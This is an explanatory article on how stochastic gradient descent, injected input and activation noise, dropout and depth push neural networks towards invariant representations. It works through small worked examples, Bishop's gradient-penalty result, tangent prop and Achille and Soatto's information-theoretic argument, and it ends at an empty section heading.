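# How stochastic gradient descent and injected noise bias neural networks towards invariant representations

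## What an invariant representation is and where it can come from

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input x (such as the pixels of a photograph) into an output (such as the label "cat"). It computes this output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each resulting number, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations. They depend on x through the earlier layers, and as a function of x they form the layer's representation, z.

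Position, lighting and background clutter vary between photographs but have no bearing on whether they show a cat. Anything that changes the input but carries no information about the target y is a nuisance, n. An invariant representation stays the same when the nuisance changes. Trained networks often become partly invariant, and it is not obvious why, because an ordinary loss function measures only how wrong the outputs are. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, called this a riddle. They wrote that careful design can make a network insensitive to shifts and small deformations, but that the network has to learn to ignore the more complicated nuisances of a particular dataset, which neither the loss nor the design requires. Their answer, which belongs to a line of work that began in the 1990s, is that randomness during training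 and the stacking of layers together push the network towards invariance.

### Gradient descent and its noise

Training starts from random weights θ and lowers the loss L(θ), the average error over N training examples. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the slope of the loss over all N examples and takes a small step downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a random batch of b examples at each step, which is far cheaper. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The batch gradient is right on average and wrong on any given step, so one can write the SGD update as the full gradient plus noise, as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, do:

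θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ), where ξₜ averages to zero over the choice of batch.

If a model has a single weight and two training examples whose gradients are 3 and −1, the full gradient is their average, 1. A batch of one example gives either 3 or −1, so the noise ξ is +2 or −2, with variance 4. With a batch of b examples, drawn with replacement, the variance is 4/b. When steps are small, the strength of the noise over many steps depends on η/b, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch makes SGD noisier.

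This noise differs from uniform random jitter in two ways that matter for invariance. First, it comes entirely from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it moves the weights only in directions in which those gradients differ. Second, it can vanish when a network is large enough to fit its data perfectly. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* that if the loss is made up of non-negative terms, one per example, a training loss of zero makes every example's gradient zero, which leaves no noise.

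Injected noise is randomness that an engineer adds on purpose. It can be added to the inputs, weights, labels or activations. Dropout, for instance, sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. The engineer chooses the strength of the noise, which need not decrease as the network fits the training data better.

### Two definitions of invariance

The older definition is exact. Let g stand for a transformation of the input, such as a shift by three pixels, and g·x for the transformed input. A function f is invariant to a set of transformations if

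f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the set.

This works well for shifts and rotations but less well for clutter, such as the objects behind a cat in a photo, because no one has a simple list of the transformations that rearrange it.

The statistical definition avoids the list by using mutual information. The mutual information I(a;b) is the amount, in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Suppose a lamp was on in a random half of the photographs, and let n record whether it was on. If some activation in the representation z is 1 whenever the lamp was on and 0 otherwise, it determines n, so I(z;n) is one bit. If the activation matches n 89% of the time, it carries about half a bit. If its values are distributed identically with the lamp on and off, it carries no information about n. Achille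 and Soatto define a nuisance by I(y;n) = 0 and an invariant representation by I(z;n) = 0. Their definition of a nuisance is broad enough that, for discrete labels, one can write any input as a function of its label and a single nuisance.

The two definitions are not equivalent. In a one-bit example from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), n and u are independent tosses of a fair coin, and z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Given n alone, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(z;n) = 0, yet changing n while holding u fixed always changes z. Fawkes and Evans prove that even for a binary output, no set of independence conditions bounds how often the output would stay the same if n changed. Exact invariance implies I(z;n) = 0 when n varies independently of everything else in the input, but not otherwise. For example, if the large cats and large dogs in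 a dataset stand in brighter light, a representation of size carries information about lighting, even though changing the lighting would not alter the representation.

Invariance is also useless by itself, since any constant function is invariant, as Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) note in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*. A useful representation z should also be sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything x reveals about the target y, so I(z;y) = I(x;y). Among sufficient representations, a minimal one keeps the least information about x. A sufficient representation may not be able to achieve perfect invariance, in which case invariance is a matter of degree, and a less sensitive representation is more invariant.

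### Ignoring a nuisance at the output or in the features

A network may give the same answer whether a lamp is on or off, even though its hidden activations change. Its output is then invariant to the lamp, but its features are not. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) splits a network into a feature extractor followed by a classifier and proves that exact feature invariance implies output invariance, but not the reverse. If the features are the same with the lamp on or off, the classifier receives the same input and gives the same output. If the features differ, the output can still be invariant, for example when the last layer gives the lamp activation a weight of zero.

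We can therefore infer little about the hidden layers from the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that, in two-layer linear networks, different hidden representations can produce the same input-output function. This matters when someone reuses the hidden layers for a new task, because a new classifier trained on them may start using information the old one ignored. Kvinge and colleagues also found that convolutional networks with random, untrained weights had features that were much less invariant to rotation than those of trained networks, but outputs that were more invariant. They suspect that an untrained network's output hardly changes with its input.

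### Where invariance can come from

Some invariance comes from the architecture. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image, so when the image shifts by a whole number of pixels, the activations shift with it, except near the edges. This predictable response is called equivariance. Pooling then replaces each neighbourhood of activations with its maximum or average, which discards exact position. These guarantees are weaker in practice. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) found that an untrained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional image classifier, was equivariant to shifts but not invariant to them. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) traced many violations of equivariance to aliasing, the distortion that appears when a layer creates finer detail than its grid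 of activations can hold. It also found that trained vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than trained convolutional networks, even though their design has no explicit bias towards equivariance.

That last result suggests that invariance can come from the training data. If cats appear in every position and every light, a network that relies on position or light will fit them badly. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and identified variation in the training data as the main source of invariance. Augmentation, which randomly transforms the training images, increased invariance to shifts only slightly. Training reduced invariance to rotation, which accounts for little of the variation in ImageNet. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) also reports that small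 networks trained on augmented images of handwritten digits came closer to invariance when they had more training examples.

Injected noise is another possible source of invariance. If noise perturbs the inputs or activations during training, a network that is very sensitive to them has a higher loss because its output fluctuates, so training favours lower sensitivity.

The remaining possible source of invariance is the optimiser. A large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data equally well, and training ends at one of them. Implicit regularisation is a preference among these solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. Lavie and colleagues give the standard example: in linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. SGD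 reaches the same solution, so noise does not cause this preference. People usually credit SGD noise with a different preference, for flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The textbook derivation assumes that the noise is roughly equally strong in all directions, which is not true of real SGD noise. Achille and colleagues link flatness to invariance through the information in the weights, a measure of how precisely one must store the weights to keep the fit.

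Depth could strengthen any of these effects, because each layer can drop information that the layers above it cannot recover. Lavie and colleagues say the theoretical role of depth is not fully understood. So the question is how much invariance injected noise, the optimiser and depth add to what architecture and data already supply. Architecture and data supply more than one might expect, as a model with two weights shows.

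### A model with two inputs

Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the target y = x₁. The second input is a pure nuisance, and the model's sensitivity to it is simply w₂. The example simplifies one in He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for w₂ on a single training example is

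(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − x₁) · x₂

Suppose first that x₂ varies independently of x₁, with mean zero and variance σ². Over many examples, the terms containing x₁x₂ then average to zero, so the gradient with respect to w₂ is w₂σ². Each GD step multiplies w₂ by (1 − ησ²). With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, a starting value of 0.5 falls below 0.003 in 50 steps. Fitting the data is enough to shrink w₂, without SGD noise, a hidden layer or a penalty on the weights, because a nonzero w₂ adds error that nothing else in the model can cancel.

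The pressure weakens as the nuisance varies less. At σ = 0.1 the same reduction takes about 5,300 steps, and He and colleagues prove a similar slowdown for deep linear networks, where training time is inversely proportional to the variance. A smaller σ also requires more data when the target is not an exact linear function of x₁. Chance correlations in a finite sample then leave w₂ at a residue of order 1/(σ√N), so if σ is ten times smaller, reaching the same residue takes a hundred times as many examples.

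Now suppose x₂ is zero in every training example. The last factor in the gradient is then always zero, so w₂ stays at its initial value of 0.5, while training drives w₁ to 1 and the loss to zero. If the trained model is then given an input with x₂ = 2, its output is off by 1. We call x₂ an unvaried direction, meaning a direction in input space along which the training data never change.

SGD does not help. Every example's gradient for w₂ is zero, so every batch average is zero, and the noise has no component along w₂ at any learning rate or batch size. Starting w₂ at zero would give perfect insensitivity, but the credit would go to the initialisation. (If x₂ is stuck at some other constant and the model also has an adjustable additive constant, training pins down only their combined contribution, and w₂ still ends up somewhere that depends on where it began.)

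The same holds for models with many weights. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that in a linear classifier with several classes, gradient descent leaves unchanged any part of the weights orthogonal to all the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to a nonlinear network in which GD or SGD trains the first layer. If the data are zero in ℓ of the d input dimensions, and k of the m hidden units are active at a given data point, then with high probability when ℓ is large, the slope of the output across the unvaried dimensions is at least √(kℓ/(2md)). With half the units active and half the dimensions unvaried, this bound is about 0.35, however long training runs. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing squared weights reduces the sensitivity.

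Real images come fairly close to this situation. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The data vary so little along most of the remaining directions that fitting them has only a weak effect on the weights there.

### Three ways to measure it

In the two-input model, the sensitivity is w₂. In real networks, researchers mostly use one of three measures, each of which misses some cases.

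One measure is an estimate of I(z;n). It needs no list of transformations, but it is hard to obtain. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a lower bound computed from N samples, if it holds with high confidence for every possible distribution, will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 50,000 samples that is about 38 bits. This limit is harmless for a lamp that is on or off, but serious for a nuisance as rich as background clutter. Without noise, a trained network's output is a deterministic function of its input, and Achille and colleagues note that the mutual information between the two is then infinite. Any finite figure for such a network reflects noise or rounding that the analyst introduced. Mutual information also ignores scale, so a faint but readable trace of the lamp counts as much as a strong one. And as the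 two coins showed, a value of zero does not mean that z would stay the same if n changed.

The second measure is how far the features move when the input is transformed. Bouchacourt and colleagues divide the distance between the features of an image and those of its transformed copy by the typical distance between the features of two random images, then subtract the result from one, so a score of 1 means the features did not move. Without a baseline like this, a network that squeezed all its features towards a single point would appear invariant. Even with a baseline, the result depends on the choice of distance. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks built to be equivariant to rotation. The equivariant networks had more invariant features by Euclidean distance but less invariant features by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between feature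 vectors. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives a general reason for caution. One can multiply the hidden features by any invertible matrix and reverse this in the next layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the cosine similarities.

This measure also needs a transformation one can apply, and the result can depend on how it is applied. Gruver and colleagues show that tests using whole-pixel shifts miss aliasing entirely. A large change in the features is ambiguous, because they may have lost information about the original image or only rearranged it. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) distinguishes these cases by testing whether a linear map can recover one set of features from the other. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest,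 on a scale where unchanged features score 1. Equivariance fell from about 0.95 over the same layers.

The third measure is the input gradient, the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. Its component along a nuisance direction measures the output's local sensitivity to that nuisance; in the two-input model it is w₂. Gruver and colleagues use a related measure, the rate at which the output departs from equivariance as a shift or rotation begins. Derivatives take little compute and are easy to use in theorems, but they describe the function only very close to one input. Melamed and colleagues caution that a large gradient does not guarantee a large change in the output, and they prove the change separately. For example, the function 0.001·sin(1000x₂) has a slope of up to 1, but its value never changes by more than 0.002. A small gradient does not rule out a large change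 either, since a step function is flat almost everywhere and still jumps. The gradient of the output also does not show whether the hidden layers ignore the nuisance.

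## Injected noise as a penalty on sensitivity, from the 1990s to now

The oldest explanation of how noise could make a network ignore part of its input also relies on the input gradient. In the early 1990s engineers found that a network often did better on new data if they added a little random noise to each training input, drawing fresh noise each time they used the example. Sietsma and Dow reported such experiments in 1991. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that on average the noise adds a penalty on the squared input gradient to the loss. (Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for penalties on a function's squared derivatives.) The penalty applies to every input direction in which the output is sensitive, whether or not that direction is a nuisance.

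### From noise to a penalty

Take a network with one output f(x), a target y and a residual r = f(x) − y. Add Gaussian noise ε to the input, with independent components that have mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Every term with a single εᵢ averages to zero. The product εᵢεⱼ also averages to zero, unless i = j, when it averages to σ². Up to terms of order σ⁴, this leaves

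E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ r² + σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + σ² r Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The expected loss is the clean loss, plus σ² times the squared length of the input gradient, plus a curvature term that grows with the residual. (Bishop, who credits Webb with an earlier version of the formula, prints the curvature term with half this weight. Trying f(x) = x² at x = 0 shows that the weight above is right, and the difference does not affect Bishop's conclusion.)

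The curvature term can be negative. Where the output is too low and the function curves upwards, noise raises the average output and so reduces the error. Because the term has no lower limit, the formula is unsuitable as a loss to minimise directly.

Bishop's main result is that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data, the targets at a given x scatter around a mean m(x), and this mean is the output that minimizes the clean squared loss. Averaging the curvature term over the targets replaces the residual r with f(x) − m(x). Small noise moves the best f away from m by an amount of order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴. Individual residuals may still be large, since only their average at each x has to be small.

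This argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to fit m(x), there is enough data to estimate m(x) accurately, the noise is small, and training has nearly finished. Early in training, or in a network too small for its task, the curvature term can matter as much as the gradient term. In a linear model, the curvature is zero and the penalty is exact for noise of any size. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its curvature is all at the kinks between the pieces, where the Taylor expansion fails.

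For classifiers, Bishop derives a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the output is a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the penalty simplifies to ½σ² p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of a. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty for the same gradient is about 25 times smaller when the classifier is this confident.

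The penalty acts at the training examples and constrains the function much less between them. For a finite training set and Gaussian input noise of any standard deviation σ, the function that minimizes the expected squared loss is a weighted average of the training targets, in which example xᵢ has weight proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). With two examples, x = 0 with target 0 and x = 1 with target 1, and σ = 0.1, this function is almost flat around each example and climbs between them with a slope of up to 25. A straight line through both points has a slope of 1. Input noise can therefore make a flexible network insensitive near each training image but very sensitive somewhere between two images with different labels.

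Bishop suggested minimising the gradient penalty directly instead of adding noise. In a technical report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, he argued that an explicit penalty should be the method of choice for most practical applications. An explicit penalty also lets the engineer choose which slopes to penalise, although choosing the direction of the noise does the same.

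### Noise along one direction

If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the same derivation gives the penalty ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f. For f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and σ = 0.1, isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, gives a penalty of 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25, while noise along x₂ alone gives 0.01 × 16 = 0.16. If x₂ is the nuisance, the other 0.09 of the isotropic penalty falls on the slope along x₁, which the task needs.

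The damage from isotropic noise depends on how strongly the useful input varies. If the target is 3x₁ and x₁ has variance s², noise of variance σ² moves the best weight on x₁ from 3 to 3s²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 0.1, that weight is 2.97 when s = 1 but only 1.5 when s = 0.1. Isotropic noise therefore suppresses whatever varies weakly, including a faint detail that distinguishes two classes.

For a nuisance such as a shift, the relevant direction differs from image to image. Shift a picture slightly to the right, by a fraction α of a pixel, and each pixel value changes by roughly α times some rate. The list of these rates is the tangent vector t of the transformation at that image. If α is random with mean zero and variance σ², the input noise is αt and the penalty is

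σ² (t · ∇f)²

This penalises only the derivative of the output along the shift. Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced a penalty of this form in the early 1990s under the name tangent prop, adding it explicitly to the loss. Todd Leen showed in 1995 that training on transformed copies of the data has the same effect as the penalty if the transformations are small and the model is flexible enough to fit the mean target. The penalty's coefficient is then the variance of the transformation.

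Tangent prop comes closer than isotropic noise to the definition of invariance, but it works only for transformations that someone can write down and differentiate, which excludes most clutter. It also penalizes only a derivative, which is local, so an output that does not respond to a shift of a tenth of a pixel may still respond to a shift of ten pixels.

Both kinds of input noise constrain the network's output but only partly constrain its hidden layers. In a two-layer linear network f(x) = v · Wx, the tangent penalty is σ²(v · Wt)². This is zero whenever the output weights v are perpendicular to Wt, the rate at which the hidden layer changes as the shift begins, so the output can be insensitive to the shift even when the hidden features are highly sensitive to it.

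### Directions in which the data never change

Unlike SGD noise, input noise can reduce a network's sensitivity to a nuisance that is absent from the training data. In the two-input model, SGD left w₂ at 0.5 when the nuisance x₂ was zero in every training example.

Training with noise of variance σ² added to x₂ contributes ½σ²w₂² to the average loss, if the loss is half the squared error. On average, this term shrinks w₂ exactly as fast as if the nuisance itself had variance σ² in the data. With σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the output error for an input with x₂ = 2 falls from 1 to about 0.005 after 5,300 steps. The strength of the noise affects only how long this takes, because the best value of w₂ is zero for any σ above zero. No other value fits the training data better.

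A linear model that is flat near x₂ = 0 is flat everywhere, but a deep network may not be. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost never moves x₂ beyond 0.4, so training never tests the network at x₂ = 2. The exact solution above ignores x₂ at any distance, because all the training examples share the same x₂ and its contribution to the examples' weights cancels. But a real network fits that solution only where noisy examples fall, and beyond them its output depends on its architecture and initial weights.

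### Noise in the hidden layers

An engineer can also add noise to the activations of a hidden layer. Write h(x) for the layer's activations and F(h) for the rest of the network, so that f(x) = F(h(x)). Independent noise of variance σ² on each activation gives the penalty

σ² Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ)²

plus a curvature term that behaves as before. By the chain rule, the output's sensitivity to an input xᵢ is Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ). Activation noise penalises only the first factor, which is how strongly the output depends on each hidden unit. The second factor, how strongly the hidden unit depends on the nuisance, does not appear in the penalty.

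Suppose a single hidden unit computes h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, the output is vh, the target is x₁, and x₂ is again zero throughout training. Noise on h adds a multiple of v² to the loss. The gradient for u₂ is still zero, so the hidden unit remains as sensitive to x₂ as it was at the start. The output's sensitivity to x₂ is vu₂, and the noise can reduce it only by shrinking v, which also scales the output's response to x₁.

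Training can preserve the fit by raising u₁ as v falls, but both change slowly. If x₁ has variance 1, u₁ and v both start at 1, and the noise is replaced by its average effect, then with σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, v takes about 4,500 steps to halve and about 2.5 million to fall to a tenth of its starting value. An activation function that limits h, or a penalty on squared weights, stops this drift earlier.

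If x₂ has a hidden unit to itself, noise on that unit drives its outgoing weight to zero, so the output stops responding to x₂. The unit itself still responds to x₂, so this is again output invariance without feature invariance.

The effect of injected noise also depends on whether it enters before or after the activation function. A ReLU whose input is zero outputs zero. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to that input raises the ReLU's average output to about 0.04, because the ReLU passes positive noise and blocks negative noise. The later layers adapt to this higher average, which disappears when the noise is switched off. *Paradoxical Noise Preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) studied recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time. Networks trained with noise inside the activation function performed better with noise than without it, while those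 trained with noise outside it did not. A penalty on slopes does not describe how noise becomes part of a network's computation in this way.

Noise added to the weights or labels works differently. Noise on the weights limits how much information they can store. Zero-mean noise on the labels only adds a constant to the expected squared loss, so it can affect the learned network only through the path that SGD takes.

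### Hidden noise in the shape of a nuisance

The formula suggests that activation noise can target a particular nuisance if it is added along the directions in which that nuisance moves the hidden layer. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tried this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026). They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. Then they modified the training images, for instance by rotating them, and recorded how the activations of the second convolutional layer changed. They used the covariance matrix of these changes to set the shape of the noise. Finally, they froze all layers up to and including the noisy one and, with the noise on, retrained the later layers for ten epochs on unmodified images.

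With this covariance, the penalty is, to first order, the variance of the change in output that the modification causes. The method is therefore close to tangent prop applied inside the network, but it uses one covariance for all images instead of a separate tangent for each.

Preble and colleagues compared this shaped noise with two controls that had the same average variance per activation. The first used noise that varied in strength from unit to unit but was independent between units, and the second used isotropic noise. The table gives accuracy on modified test images, averaged over ten runs. AutoPGD is an adversarial attack that uses the network's gradients to find small input changes that make it fail.

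| Modification of the test images | Shaped noise | Independent noise, strength set per unit | Isotropic noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Change of perspective | 72% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Change of brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
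| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Isotropic noise did almost nothing to reduce sensitivity to rotation, although it penalises sensitivity in every direction, including those in which rotation moves the activations. This is probably because the total variance was fixed, so isotropic noise spread it over every dimension of the layer and only a small share fell on the few that rotation affects. Setting the noise strength separately for each unit did not help either, which implies that the useful information lies in how the units change together.

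The noise mostly helped only against the modification it was derived from. For most of the natural modifications, noise derived from a different one gave little or no benefit over no noise. Preble and colleagues conclude that the method does not encode a universal invariance. Stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images, and the best strength depended on the modification. Raising the variance per activation from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy from 45% to 55% under a moderate AutoPGD attack, but reduced it from 70% to 64% under moderate motion blur.

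Adversarial attacks were the exception to the poor transfer. Noise derived from one gradient-based attack worked about as well against the others. So did noise derived from how Gaussian pixel noise moves the hidden layer. Under a weak AutoPGD attack, it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise derived from AutoPGD itself. Under a strong AutoPGD attack, it gave 33%, compared with 25%. Bishop's result offers an explanation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ. Pixel noise of variance σ² moves the hidden layer with covariance σ²JJᵀ. Hidden noise with that covariance gives the penalty σ²∇FᵀJJᵀ∇F, which equals σ² times the squared length of the gradient of F with respect to the input. It therefore penalises the slopes that gradient-based attacks exploit. Training directly on attacked images still worked better, giving 74% accuracy under PGD, a related attack, compared with 57% for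 shaped noise.

The experiment measured accuracy but did not measure the features themselves. The weights at and below the noisy layer were frozen, so the features there could not have become more invariant. All the improvement came from later layers, which learned to give less weight to the shifts in the features they received. The method also needs pairs of clean and modified images, so someone has to identify the nuisance in advance and be able to produce it.

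### Dropout

Dropout multiplies activations where the methods above add to them. With dropout probability p, the activation hⱼ becomes zero with probability p and hⱼ/(1 − p) otherwise. Its average stays at hⱼ, and its variance is hⱼ² p/(1 − p). The second-order penalty is therefore

(p/(1 − p)) Σⱼ hⱼ² (∂F/∂hⱼ)²

This is exact for a linear output layer with squared error. Deeper in a network it is a rough approximation, because switching off half the units is not a small perturbation.

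The network can reduce the penalty by spreading a signal over more units, but not by making its activations larger and its outgoing weights smaller, because each slope is multiplied by the unit's own activation. Suppose the target is 1 and p = 0.5. With one hidden unit at activation 1, the best outgoing weight is 0.5, so the average output is 0.5. With ten identical units, the best weight is 1/11 each, and the average output is 0.91. Dropout therefore favours redundancy, but ten copies of a feature that mixes the object with the lighting are exactly as sensitive to lighting, relative to their signal, as one copy.

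Unlike additive noise, dropout does not penalize sensitivity to input directions that do not vary in the training data. If x₂ is zero in every training example, a hidden unit that responds only to x₂ always has zero activation. Dropping the unit therefore changes nothing, and its weights get no gradient from either the data or the noise.

Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to make a network robust to a nuisance missing from the training data. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (2022) includes a test of this with convolutional networks trained on clean MNIST digits, using dropout at several probabilities. Dropout did not substantially improve their accuracy on digits with Gaussian pixel noise.

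More recently, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) found a large benefit, but only in combination with a particular architecture. Their paper, *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, appeared in the journal Patterns in October 2026. They trained three-layer recurrent convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, without adding noise to the images. Each network processed an image for ten time steps and gave an answer at every step. Half the networks had feedback connections from the top layer to the bottom one. Half of those with feedback and half of those without were trained with dropout at p = 0.5. There were ten networks of each of the four types, all with about 1.6 million weights.

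On clean images, all four types reached about 70% accuracy, with the networks without feedback slightly ahead. Greco and colleagues then replaced between 5% and 95% of the pixels with noisy versions. As the noise increased, feedback lowered accuracy in networks trained without dropout but raised it in networks trained with dropout, and the networks with both were the most accurate of the four types. They also did best under strong adversarial perturbations, where feedback gave some advantage even without dropout. In idw's press release *Brain research* (2026), Greco said the team had assumed that feedback alone would be enough.

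Maier (2026) points out in *Feedback Needs Noise*, in a summary of the published version, that the tests were fairly easy. The pixel noise changed at every time step, so a recurrent network could average some of it away. The adversarial perturbations came from a separate two-layer network, which is a weaker attack than computing them on the network under test.

Maier also describes two controls. Leaving dropout on during testing reduced the accuracy of every type of network, so the benefit comes from what the network learns under dropout, not from randomness during testing. When Greco and colleagues replaced dropout with additive Gaussian noise on the activations, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage. As described above, additive noise penalises the slope at each unit, while dropout penalises the unit's whole contribution and so favours spreading the signal. That difference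 may explain the result, but the control shows only that the kind of noise matters.

Unlike Preble and colleagues, Greco and colleagues examined the network's features, specifically those in the first layer. They estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary from image to image. In networks without feedback, dropout raised the dimensionality markedly, whereas one would expect it to fall if dropout alone made a layer discard information. In networks with both feedback and dropout, the dimensionality fell when the layer combined the incoming signal with the feedback, whether the images were clean, noisy or attacked. Adding dropout to networks with feedback also made random groups of units in the combined signal carry more information about the object's class on noisy and attacked images, but less on clean ones.

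The study measured how activations differ between images and how well they indicate the class. It did not measure how far one image's features move when noise is added to the image, or how much information the features contain about the noise. A layer can contain more information about the class and still vary with the nuisance as much as before, so the study shows that the network's answers are more robust, but not that its features are more invariant.

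## The 2017 argument that less information means more invariance

The gradient penalties of the 1990s act on a network's output and can leave its hidden layers as sensitive to a nuisance as before. In 2017, Achille and Soatto posted an argument about the hidden layers themselves, published in full in 2018, that uses information rather than gradients. If a representation keeps what the task needs and little else, it can hold little information about the nuisance, so anything that limits information also produces invariance. Noise in the layers or the weights limits information, and Achille and Soatto argue that SGD has a similar effect even without added noise. The early steps of this argument are theorems with short proofs, but the step about SGD is much weaker.

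### Splitting an input into a label and a nuisance

Achille and Soatto first prove that, if the label y is discrete, one can write any input as x = f(y, n), where n is independent of y. The proof ranks each input within its class. Suppose x is an animal's height and the label is "cat" or "dog". Let n be the animal's height percentile within its class. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both classes, so n carries no information about the label, and the class and percentile together determine the height. If cat heights are spread evenly from 20 to 30 cm and dog heights from 20 to 80 cm, the 50th percentile is 25 cm for a cat and 50 cm for a dog. A photograph consists of many numbers, but in principle one can encode them as a single real number and rank that.

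This n accounts for everything in the input that the label doesn't determine, but it is an artificial variable. It combines the lighting and background with the dog's breed and posture, which are all nuisances if the only task is to tell dogs from cats.

### Why a minimal representation ignores the nuisance

The central result, Proposition 3.1, applies to any nuisance n and any sufficient representation z that depends on n only through the input:

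I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is the information z contains about the input beyond the amount needed to predict the label. When this excess is zero, z contains no information about any nuisance.

The proof starts from the fact that z is computed from x, so it cannot carry more information about y and n together than about x. This gives I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x). The left side splits into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n), where the second term is the information z gives about the label to someone who already knows n. Since n and y are independent, knowing n never makes z less informative about y. The second term is therefore at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y) when z is sufficient. Rearranging gives I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

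Suppose the label y is one fair bit, the nuisance is three more fair bits, and the input x consists of all four. Then I(x;y) = 1, and some possible representations compare as follows, in bits.

| What z contains | I(z;x) | Surplus | I(z;n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label and all three nuisance bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The label and one nuisance bit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The label only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One nuisance bit only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

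The last row violates the inequality because that representation is not sufficient. Compression alone does not produce invariance, since a network can compress its input to one bit and keep the wrong bit. The surplus also limits only the total information about the nuisance. With a surplus of one bit, the inequality allows a representation to carry one bit about the first nuisance bit and nothing about the second, or the reverse.

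For the nuisance built by ranking, Achille and Soatto show that the two sides differ by at most H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. If the input determines the label, as it nearly does in most image datasets, the difference is zero. A sufficient representation is then as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

Invariance here still has its statistical meaning. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) notes that the representation must be uninformative about the nuisance but need not stay constant when the nuisance changes. The example of the two coins showed how far these requirements can differ, but the difference disappears when the surplus is zero. For a sufficient z, the surplus equals I(z;x|y), the information z gives about the input to someone who already knows the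 label. If the surplus is zero, every cat photograph that can occur in the data produces the same distribution of z, so changing the background of one such photograph to get another doesn't change that distribution.

But zero surplus is an extreme condition. A label with ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so a minimal representation of a photograph can keep no more than that. With any surplus, z can again change with the nuisance in ways that I(z;n) does not capture.

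### The information bottleneck

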